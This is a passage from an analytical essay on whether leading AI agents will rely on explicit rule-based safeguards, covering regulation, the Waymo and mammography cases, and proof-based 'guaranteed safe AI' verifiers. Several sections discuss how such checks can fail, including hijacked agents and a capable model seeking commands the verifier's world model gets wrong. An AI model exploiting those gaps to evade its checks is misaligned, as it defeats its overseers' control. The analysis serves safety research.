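Better models also make explicit components easier to build, as with the proof checker that Claude wrote and the planner's search guides from GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that once needed a specialist to write formal rules may soon need only someone to read them. Defenders of the argument can reply that reading the rules is the hard part, and that a large collection is difficult to keep consistent however easily a model can generate it. Both points are right, and they favour short lists of simple limits over elaborate rulebooks.

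Gu usefully separates the components that a better model can replace from those it can't. He treats an agent's performance as depending on six things: the model's reasoning, its memory, the selection of what it reads, its choice of tools, the loop that runs it, and the checks that govern its actions. He considers reasoning and the selection of what the model reads the hardest to tell apart, because a stronger model can cope with a messier selection. The checks operate independently of the model's reasoning. Gu acknowledges that his scheme organises the question but doesn't measure anything. Still, it suggests that a more capable model makes up for poor support much more readily than for missing checks.

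### Which components the argument threatens

Components that help the model think are the most likely to become unnecessary as models improve. These include hand-written domain knowledge, fixed sequences of steps, editing tools that tolerate mistakes, and planners for everyday tasks. What happened to the geometry engine of 2024 will probably happen to them too.

Some restrictions on the model are nearly as likely to become unnecessary as models improve, which people who defend explicit rules tend to overlook. A list of dangerous commands relies on how a command is spelled as a proxy for what it does. Models can often recognise a dangerous command that a simple pattern misses, and they will get better at this. The same applies to approval prompts. Claude Code gives much of the work of approving actions to a model, and other products will likely do the same.

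It is harder to predict whether better models will make information-flow labels unnecessary. The labels cause agents to fail some tasks, and few companies would accept that if models became almost impossible to manipulate through the text they read. But attackers have a strong incentive to keep finding new tricks, and if they succeed, the labels could be worth using for agents that handle both strangers' messages and private data.

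The argument barely applies to limits that don't depend on anybody's judgment, such as a spending cap, a folder the agent can't open or a password it never receives. A shop owner may set a refund limit even for her most trusted manager, because a good manager can still be tricked or have a bad day. The same reasoning applies to a model. The argument also doesn't weaken the case for proof checkers.

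These remaining limits are mostly small and much simpler than the knowledge-rich reasoning systems that many advocates of hybrids hope for. They are enough to keep the presence claim true, but the contribution claim is more vulnerable. As models make fewer mistakes, each limit will stop fewer of them, and an experiment that removes it may show no difference except when someone is attacking the agent.

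## The argument that regulated uses will require explicit rules

A regulator can require a safeguard even if an experiment that removes it shows no difference. The case for hybrid systems therefore doesn't have to rest on weaknesses that better models may outgrow. It can start from what hospitals, airlines and banks need:

1. Regulated uses need very low failure rates.
2. Testing alone can't show that a neural network achieves them.
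3. Symbolic components can.
4. Regulators will therefore require symbolic components.
5. Frontier developers will then build them into their leading systems.

Hong and colleagues explicitly make the first three steps of this argument. If one leaked patient database could ruin a company, they argue, that company cares less about how an agent usually behaves than about whether certain actions can be "ruled out", even when someone is attacking the agent. They accept that stronger models break fewer rules, but don't see how that progress could ever give such a company enough confidence. The argument's arithmetic is mostly sound, but its account of regulators is much weaker.

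### How many trials a low failure rate takes

If an agent gets 99.9% of its actions right and its failures are independent, the chance that it completes 1,000 actions without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance, it could fail on only about one action in 19,500.

A tester who wants to confirm a low rate faces a related problem. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a clean result would be a fluke, with a chance of 5% or less, if the rate were really that high:

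(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, which gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

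Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The problem is therefore older than neural networks in aircraft and applies to hand-written code too.

Running three million trials is more practical for an agent that works on a computer. If each trial in a simulated bank cost ten cents, the whole test would cost $300,000, which a bank could afford. It would be harder to determine whether the trials resemble the agent's real work.

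### When failures are correlated

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but a neural network's failures are often related. The agent that fails on 0.1% of its actions, for example, might make all its errors in the 1% of runs where something in the conversation has confused it and it gets one action in ten wrong. Then 99% of runs of 1,000 actions would contain no errors, compared with 37% if failures were independent, but each of the other runs would contain about 100. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital would also want to know how an agent's errors are distributed.

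Correlation between trials weakens the test more. Suppose the three million trials consist of 3,000 situations, each reworded 1,000 times, and the agent passes or fails all versions of a situation together. The tester then has only 3,000 independent results. If the agent never fails, the test shows that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a limit 1,000 times weaker than three million independent trials would give.

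Thousands of copies of one model also share the same blind spots, so a single unusual message could cause thousands of failures in one day. Attackers search for inputs that work rather than picking them at random. When a developer replaces the model, trials of the old one are not direct evidence about the new one. Testing alone therefore can't establish very low failure rates in the conditions that matter most.

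### How much of the risk a rule removes

A coded rule avoids these difficulties for the harm it covers if its inputs are accurate and no action can bypass it.

The company, however, cares about its total rate of serious harm. If an agent causes such harm once in 1,000 actions, perfect rules would reduce that rate to one in a million only if they covered 99.9% of the harm. Hong and colleagues judged that a program could enforce 74% of the requirements they studied. If harm were spread evenly over those requirements, which it surely isn't, enforcing that 74% perfectly would still leave a rate of about one in 3,800.

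The same limit applies to medical paperwork. Sigloch and Benzmüller, whose system checks reports on damaged medical devices, cite research in which leading models of the time invented facts at rates of 3% to 10%. Their system catches a little over 83% of invented dates, serial numbers and similar details, so an error rate of 5% for such details would fall to about 0.85%, which is a large improvement but still far above one in a million.

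The system also blocks the model from writing about the damage until a program confirms that the record contains one of two sets of facts: the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. This guarantees that no report is written from an empty file, but the serial number in the file may still be wrong.

So the third premise holds for harms that somebody can specify, but not for the overall rate. A regulator who wanted assurance about the overall rate would still need other evidence, which most current rules call for directly.

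### What the rules ask for

| Rules | Is explicit logic required? | Is evidence of performance required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Conventional aircraft software (DO-178C) | In effect, yes | Yes, against written requirements |
| EU draft guidance on AI in aviation | No | Yes |
| Road-vehicle safety standards | No | Yes, as part of a safety argument |
| Medical-device rules, EU and US | No | Yes |
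| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No | No set level; developers publish and report |

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on credit or assists in robotic surgery. A shop's refund agent doesn't resemble any of these. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" and to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A probabilistic threshold is a failure rate that the provider considers tolerable, so the law allows for some failures.

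The accuracy provision is just as open. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Providers may make the system robust through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Such a plan could include a rule engine, but it could also use a second neural network or a person who can switch the system off. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding one for general-purpose models.

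None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. Developers replace frontier models often, so this exemption won't cover one for long, but it could cover an older hospital product into the 2030s.

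One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and officially listed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that Parliament keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The fourth premise could most plausibly come true through a later standard. If one named rule-based monitors as an accepted way to show robustness, many companies would use them just to avoid a long argument with an assessor, even though the law didn't require them.

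A recent prohibition suggests that legislators don't think in those terms. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company whose system isn't meant to produce such images can still break the ban if they are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's explanatory text suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, classifying and filtering content, and restricting use. It counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The ban is about as close to an absolute rule as AI law gets, yet a company may satisfy it with neural safeguards that work most of the time.

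**Aviation.** The strictest software rules come closest to requiring explicit logic. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show by testing that each condition in each decision affects the result. These methods suit a program such as the airline's cancellation check, but they reveal very little about a neural network, whose code is mostly multiplication and addition and runs almost completely on any input. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

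DO-178C, however, calls for a disciplined development process rather than evidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours, which testing can't provide. A supplement, DO-333, lets engineers replace some tests with mathematical proofs, so aviation has accepted proofs for years without requiring them.

EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of regulators in September that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be difficult to derive from requirements in the conventional way. It asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, including evidence about the training data, robustness tests and monitoring in service, all within a declared "operational domain", the conditions in which the system may work. It has not refused neural networks or required a symbolic program to supervise each one.

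mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's 239-page draft guidance, describes the operational domain as a substitute for traceability. An engineer can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the system was working in conditions for which somebody had tested it. According to the post, the draft accepts that no one can exhaustively verify a system that learns or reasons, and aims for bounded uncertainty. It would even let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer qualify for a slightly lower level of scrutiny, though never where a failure would be catastrophic.

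The draft also deals with symbolic AI, but as a technique that needs assurance of its own. EASA (2026) announced in June that it had extended the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The reason given in the blog post is that a program that draws its own conclusions from a large collection of facts and rules can surprise its designers, unlike a short program whose every branch an engineer wrote and traced. Cyc would therefore fall under this guidance, while the two-line refund limit would not.

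All this is still provisional. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications to match the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for the relevant areas of aviation. Work on ED-324, a separate industry standard for machine learning in aviation, began with a statement of concerns in 2021. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date.

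One part of EASA's approach does give manufacturers an incentive to use verifiers. If engineers fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool itself may not need to qualify for safety work. An aircraft manufacturer could let a frontier model write code, check the result with a proof checker, and might then not have to show that the model is reliable. However, EASA doesn't say that the verification has to be symbolic.

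Road-vehicle standards follow a similar pattern. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI. Together they call for a structured argument from the manufacturer that the vehicle is acceptably safe, supported by analysis and tests. An independent monitor on a neural network can strengthen that argument, but a manufacturer may make the argument without one.

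The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in its intended use. A neural network with its randomness turned off is repeatable, so this does not require a symbolic program. Manufacturers must also support their claims with clinical evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer of an AI device get future changes approved in advance if it specifies the changes and how it will test each one. Nobody knows the rule by which software recognises a tumour, and neither the EU regulation nor the FDA requires manufacturers to write it down.

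**Laws for frontier developers.** Three American states directly regulate the developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the first two laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

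These laws require neither explicit logic nor a particular level of performance. A developer chooses its own safeguards, describes them publicly and reports serious failures. If it announced that its agents worked only inside a formally verified sandbox, people could hold it to that. But the laws give it no particular reason to make such a promise, and may discourage it from making one, because an auditor could find that it had broken the promise.

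### An acne clinic, a robotaxi and a breast scan

Approved uses are a better test of the fourth premise than the wording of laws, because a regulator deciding whether to approve a real product may add conditions that are not in any statute.

In October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's conditions. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

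The list is an explicit limit on what the AI may prescribe, and easily the best example here of what the fourth premise predicts. A program can enforce it in a few lines, so that no argument from a patient will produce an opioid. (Whether Nolla enforces it this way is another matter, since a limit written only in a prompt would look the same on paper.)

The staged review, by contrast, depends on a small amount of observed performance. If the physician found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, that would only rule out an error rate above 3%, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6%. Those rates would be unacceptable for a drug that could kill, but they are probably tolerable for acne creams, because the list has already excluded the worst outcomes. The list, which is the symbolic part, limits how bad a mistake can be but can't determine whether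 the patient has acne. The statistical evidence is used to estimate how often mistakes happen.

The case for Waymo's driverless cars relies much more on their driving record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers a great deal of driving.

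In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't settle the question before the cars went on sale. Waymo has now driven almost that distance, mostly while carrying customers. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because a single fatal failure would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and Waymo has changed its software many times. The evidence on injuries, which are far more common, is already strong. Testing can apparently show a good deal about a neural system if regulators let the system operate while the evidence comes in, and if they compare it with a human driver instead of holding it to one failure in a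 billion hours.

The record also illustrates correlated failure. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no one was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. Carscoops (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had issued two recalls by the end of the month, one of them without a fix. An average over 270 million miles had not revealed that several cars could mishandle the same situation.

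Waymo's system does contain explicit parts. The cars use detailed prebuilt maps of features such as lanes and traffic signals. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a separate layer in the car that validates the paths its neural network generates. Waymo doesn't publish the code, so outsiders can't judge how much of this layer consists of written rules. By the definition used here, the car is very probably a hybrid. But the public case for its safety is based on a comparison of crashes and doesn't include a proof about the validation layer. California responded with a simple explicit rule about where the cars may go, which Waymo could obey without retraining anything.

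The Swedish mammography trial is the hardest case for the first premise. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance.

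The better method still missed nearly one cancer in five. A regulator who insisted on a failure rate of one in a million could not approve it, or the radiologists it was compared with. The result was impressive because of the comparison, and a trial can measure a difference between 80.5% and 73.8% without a formal description of a tumour. The trial did include one explicit rule. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, and scans with the highest score went to two radiologists while the others went to one. This rule provided no guarantee about the cancers to which the AI gave a low score.

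These cases only partly fit the fourth premise. Regulators impose simple limits, such as a list of creams or a ban on freeways, particularly when a product is new or has just gone wrong, and judge the rest by results. Flight controls are different because a failure could kill hundreds of people, so regulators can't wait for crashes to show whether a system is safe. The argument is strongest for flight controls, but general-purpose models are hardly used in that field.

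### Who has to comply

Even if a regulator required explicit rules for loan decisions, a bank using a frontier model could write those rules into its own software, and the model's developer wouldn't have to change anything. The software might block any refusal that a loan officer hasn't signed, and any loan above a fixed share of the applicant's income.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts under European law as the provider of the new system. A bank that does this is then broadly responsible for managing the risks, running the tests and proving compliance. The original developer must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing, but these duties don't require it to put a rule engine in the model's harness.

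The developer can avoid even these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Another paragraph of the same article requires companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. How these two provisions fit together may depend on guidance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain.

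In the EU, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties concern evidence and procedure, much as the American state laws do. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models and was instead pointing developers to a voluntary code of practice.

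The forecast's three safety claims concern the default settings of five leading general-purpose agents, and the reliance claim also concerns the developer's own argument for safety. A bank's loan rules, Nolla's list of creams and Waymo's validation layer therefore don't count towards any of them. By 2035, nearly every regulated use of AI could involve a hybrid system without the leading agents containing any more symbolic machinery than they do today.

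Aviation is even more separate from frontier AI. mefby's post reports that EASA's draft describes artificial general intelligence as currently impossible to certify and allows ready-made language models only cautiously, with strict limits on how critical their role can be. Manufacturers are more likely to build small networks for single tasks, like those that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions.

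The commercial version of the last premise looks more plausible than the legal one. Hong and colleagues point out that the company running an agent bears most of the risk if the agent does damage. Such companies are good customers, and they want controls that their staff can't turn off. Codex and Claude Code already let organisations impose settings that employees can't override. A developer that wants to sell agents to banks and hospitals has good reason to improve those controls, and may find it simplest to ship the same harness to everyone.

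That would help keep the presence claim true. It supports the other two claims less, because the developer would supply the engine and each customer would write the rules. The engine might have little to enforce in a default installation, which has no rules from a hospital or bank. A developer could also offer customers a model judge that applies their plain-English policies. If the judge's record were good enough, most of the regulators discussed here would not object in principle.

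## Proposals to guarantee safety by proof

Some researchers expect that statistics and a few simple limits won't be enough once AI systems become much more capable, and want developers to prove that an action is safe before a system may take it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If leading developers adopted the plan, the reliance claim would be true, because their whole argument for safety would depend on proofs.

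### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the system's actions meet the specification. Sometimes it is enough to prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

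The AI that proposes the action can be any neural network. Nobody has to understand it, because none of its proposals takes effect until the verifier accepts the proof. The framework therefore avoids one standard objection to formal methods, that model weights are "just completely intractable to reason about", as Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework and now directs the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, largely agrees, but says that the proofs are about the proposed action and the world model, not the weights.

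"Guaranteed" covers a wide range, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier separately. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 4, where someone has verified the model as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. The written policy that Claude Code's model judge applies is a level 2 specification because it is plain English that a neural network interprets. Codex's command rules are roughly level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Neither product has a world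 model in this sense.

### One change to a power grid

Suppose a town draws 100 megawatts (MW) through two identical power lines. Each line carries 50 MW and can safely carry 80. A maintenance agent reads a work order to clear a fault code by disconnecting one line, and proposes `open_line(2)`. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to use it.

The world model uses the current demand and grid layout to predict that the remaining line would carry all 100 MW. The specification requires every line to stay within its limit, so the verifier rejects the command. At night, when demand is 70 MW, the same command passes.

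The proof in this case is a single comparison. Demand changes from minute to minute, though, so a more useful proof would cover a range. If demand might be anything from 60 to 75 MW, the verifier has to establish that the line stays within 80 MW for every value in that range. In this example, it can do that by checking only the highest value.

Rafy (2026) built TwinGridShield, a checker of this kind for a standard test grid with five generators and 20 lines. For each command, it solves simplified power equations and tests whether the grid would stay connected, whether lines and generators would stay within their limits, and whether too many customers would lose supply. This typically takes 0.18 milliseconds. A random program stood in for a hijacked agent and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A check of the commands' format let through all 421, a filter for suspicious text let through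 210, and TwinGridShield let through none.

Rafy used the same equations to decide which commands were unsafe and to check them, so the zero shows only that the program worked as intended. This result matches a short proof that no approved command breaks the specification. The proof assumes that every command goes through the checker, that the equipment carries out only approved commands, and that the model correctly predicts everything the specification mentions.

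Rafy then tested the checker with the last assumption violated. When the lines' real limits were 20% lower than the model's figures, the checker accepted 30.09% of unsafe commands. When demand at each point differed from the measurements by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63%. Errors in demand do less damage because some are too high and others too low.

The same thing can happen in the town. If the line's true limit is 64 MW rather than 80, the command that the verifier approved at 70 MW overloads it. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the line could carry 80 MW. An operator could guard against this by entering the lowest plausible limit, but the verifier would then reject the command whenever demand was above 64 MW, even if the line could carry 80.

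Several designs apply the idea to software agents. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) extends the proof from one action to a sequence. The system starts in a safe state, an approved action leads to another safe state, and a blocked action changes nothing, so every state the system reaches is safe. The proof assumes that actions have no side effects outside the model. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent must supply a proof with each action. The proof covers every effect in the model, but showing that the action is safe in the world requires a further argument. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes proofs that a company could check without seeing the private data behind them, which would help when two companies' agents deal with each other. None of these designs makes the model more accurate.

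### What the guarantee is worth

Let e be the highest probability of harm if the world model and specification are right, and let d be the probability that at least one of them is wrong. Harm can happen in either situation, so:

P(harm) = P(harm, and they are right) + P(harm, and one is wrong) ≤ e + d

With e at one in a million and d at one in a hundred, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1%. If a better proof made e a thousand times smaller, the bound would still be about 1%, whereas halving d would nearly halve the bound.

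The bound is pessimistic because it treats harm as certain whenever the model or specification is wrong. Rafy's checker still stopped about 70% of unsafe commands when its figures for the lines were badly off. If that rate applied here, a hijacked agent that proposed one unsafe command would get it through with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. That is lower than 1%, but 3,000 times higher than one in a million. Rafy's commands also came from a random program, whereas an attacker, or a capable model trying to get round the verifier, would look for commands that the world model gets wrong. The pessimistic bound is therefore the sensible one to use against such an opponent.

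Someone also has to estimate d. If the only evidence is trials, establishing a very small d takes millions of them, which is the burden the proof was supposed to remove. Established science can replace many of those trials, as with the equations for power lines, which engineers have used for generations. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That is a more than 60-fold improvement, but 0.4% is still far above one in a million.

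Requiring an action to be safe according to two world models can help only if the models' errors are independent. If the same wrong figure for a power line is copied into both, an unsafe action could pass both checks.

Stating these uncertainties at least makes a guarantee less misleading. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, includes its deployment assumptions in the bound as named error terms, one of which covers gaps in the record of the agent's actions. Few proposals do this, and a reader who sees only the word "proved" is likely to overlook d and think only of e.

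### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the two most substantial critiques of the framework, argues that d will stay large for the threats people care about most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software would not fail because of internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

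Biology is even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and Dickson sees no prospect of simulating a body for long enough to prove that a new virus is harmless.

Ammann replies that a model has to be cautious, but not exact. For example, you can correctly claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so nobody needs to simulate the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

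This works well for the power lines, because engineers know which quantities matter and can put safe limits on them. It works less well for the virus, because someone would have to be sure that the test covered every way into a cell, and a substance can be poisonous without infecting anyone. Ammann seems to concede part of this in a 2026 plan for the British programme, which suggests that verification in fields such as epidemiology and climate may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, even though a perfectly consistent model can still be false.

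Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies. One is that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the results, so accurate world models must be possible. This is reasonable for deliberate plots, but the AI's knowledge may be spread over billions of weights that no one can read, so people may not be able to use it in a proof. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, because the agent can cause that harm without predicting it.

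Their other reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit, which is a real advantage. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a proof is meaningful as evidence because its limits are stated. Still, a real-world trial includes effects that no one thought of and that a proof therefore leaves out. The two methods depend on different assumptions, which seems a good reason to use both.

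Dickson also predicted that AI wouldn't do much to overcome these obstacles until it was too late. He did expect AI to help find proofs, and it has helped a great deal, most obviously in the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Such progress makes a small e much easier to achieve. He mainly doubted that AI would help with modelling and specification, which determine d, and there is less evidence of progress on those.

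### Whether the hard part has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. In his view, adding a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing the threats and working out why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

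Ammann answers that most approaches to safety have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that an explicit specification at least lets outsiders look for the gap. The specification also doesn't have to capture everything people value, since it can just list the states that a system must never enter.

Sometimes an even weaker requirement is enough, namely that a trusted backup could still make the system safe. For example, a neural network might control a self-driving car freely while a simple program keeps checking that there is room to brake. The program takes over when there is barely enough room. The verifier then needs a model of braking but not a definition of good driving.

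Replacing one problem with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier. Measuring what a power line will carry is far simpler than finding out what a network with a trillion weights will do. Harm is harder to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that people disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful, and that a measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimises against it. The sorting routine that returned an empty list is a small example of that failure.

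Hatfield-Dodds also objects on commercial grounds to building verified tools instead of general AI, as some advocates propose. He expects machine learning to outcompete such tools at whatever it does best. Someone could also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Ammann accepts that the framework doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems. Many narrow applications could together provide a lot of protection. But the leading agents talk to people and take on almost any task, so an approach that excludes open-ended conversation will mostly protect the systems around those agents.

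### How long a proof lasts

Unlike a proof about numbers, which is permanent, a proof about a power line holds only as long as the line stays the same. Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. He also expects that inspectors will have to keep checking that the machine still matches the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

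(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 0.1% per hour. The formula then guarantees a 97.6% chance (0.999²⁴) of staying safe for a day, but only about a 0.02% chance for a year. The real chance of a safe year could be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof no longer provides evidence that it is.

Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful. The system can run for a day, and if nobody can verify it for the next day, it stops or switches to a safe mode. Dividing a year into 365 days doesn't help by itself, because the daily probabilities multiply to the same 0.02%. The benefit comes from inspecting the line each day and correcting the model. Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare events with the model's predictions. These would catch a generator that had started to behave oddly, but they might not catch a line whose limit had fallen from 80 to 64 MW until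 the line had to carry 70.

The system also needs a safe mode to switch to. A grid operator can usually leave the lines as they are, but a car on a motorway can't just turn off its controller. An agent halfway through moving a database might do more harm by stopping than by finishing.

Proofs about software stay valid longer because a computer can check that the program it is running is identical, bit for bit, to the one in the proof. The best evidence comes from HACMS, an American military research programme that Ammann cites. Its verified components, such as seL4 (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered only the software and did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air.

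### Which harms have a usable specification

The reliance claim needs a formal statement about at least one serious harm that a developer names as a chief risk. How soon such a statement can be written depends a good deal on the type of harm.

| Harm | What a program could check | Is there a usable specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Every protected file is unchanged or recoverable | Yes |
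| Insecure code | The code has none of a list of known flaws | Yes for listed flaws, none known for "secure" |
| Dangerous laboratory orders | The order is on an approved list | Yes for lists, could exist for some wider tests |
| Manipulation of people | Only substitutes, such as who may receive messages | No known form |
| Sabotage hidden in research | A proof or calculation is correct | Yes for formal results, no known form for the rest |

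**Deleting data.** A computer's storage is already a set of explicit states, so a world model of it can be almost exact. The specification also doesn't need to define which files matter, because it can require that after every action, each file in a protected area either has its old contents or can be restored from a copy that the agent can't touch. Under that rule, the other team could have restored the 9,100 MB file that the agent deleted. The rule requires extra storage and an exception for data that a company must erase by law. It doesn't cover data held by outside services unless they also keep copies.

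To address insecure code, Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent certain memory errors. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the original and to be free of listed kinds of vulnerability, given stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Engineers can write such specifications today, but they can't list kinds of attack that no one has invented yet. Attackers have also broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

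Proofs of safety also face a mathematical limit. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every program that keeps the safe closed without also approving some that open it. Watching a program would eventually show if it opens the safe, but when programs must not reveal a secret, no procedure can confirm every leak either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

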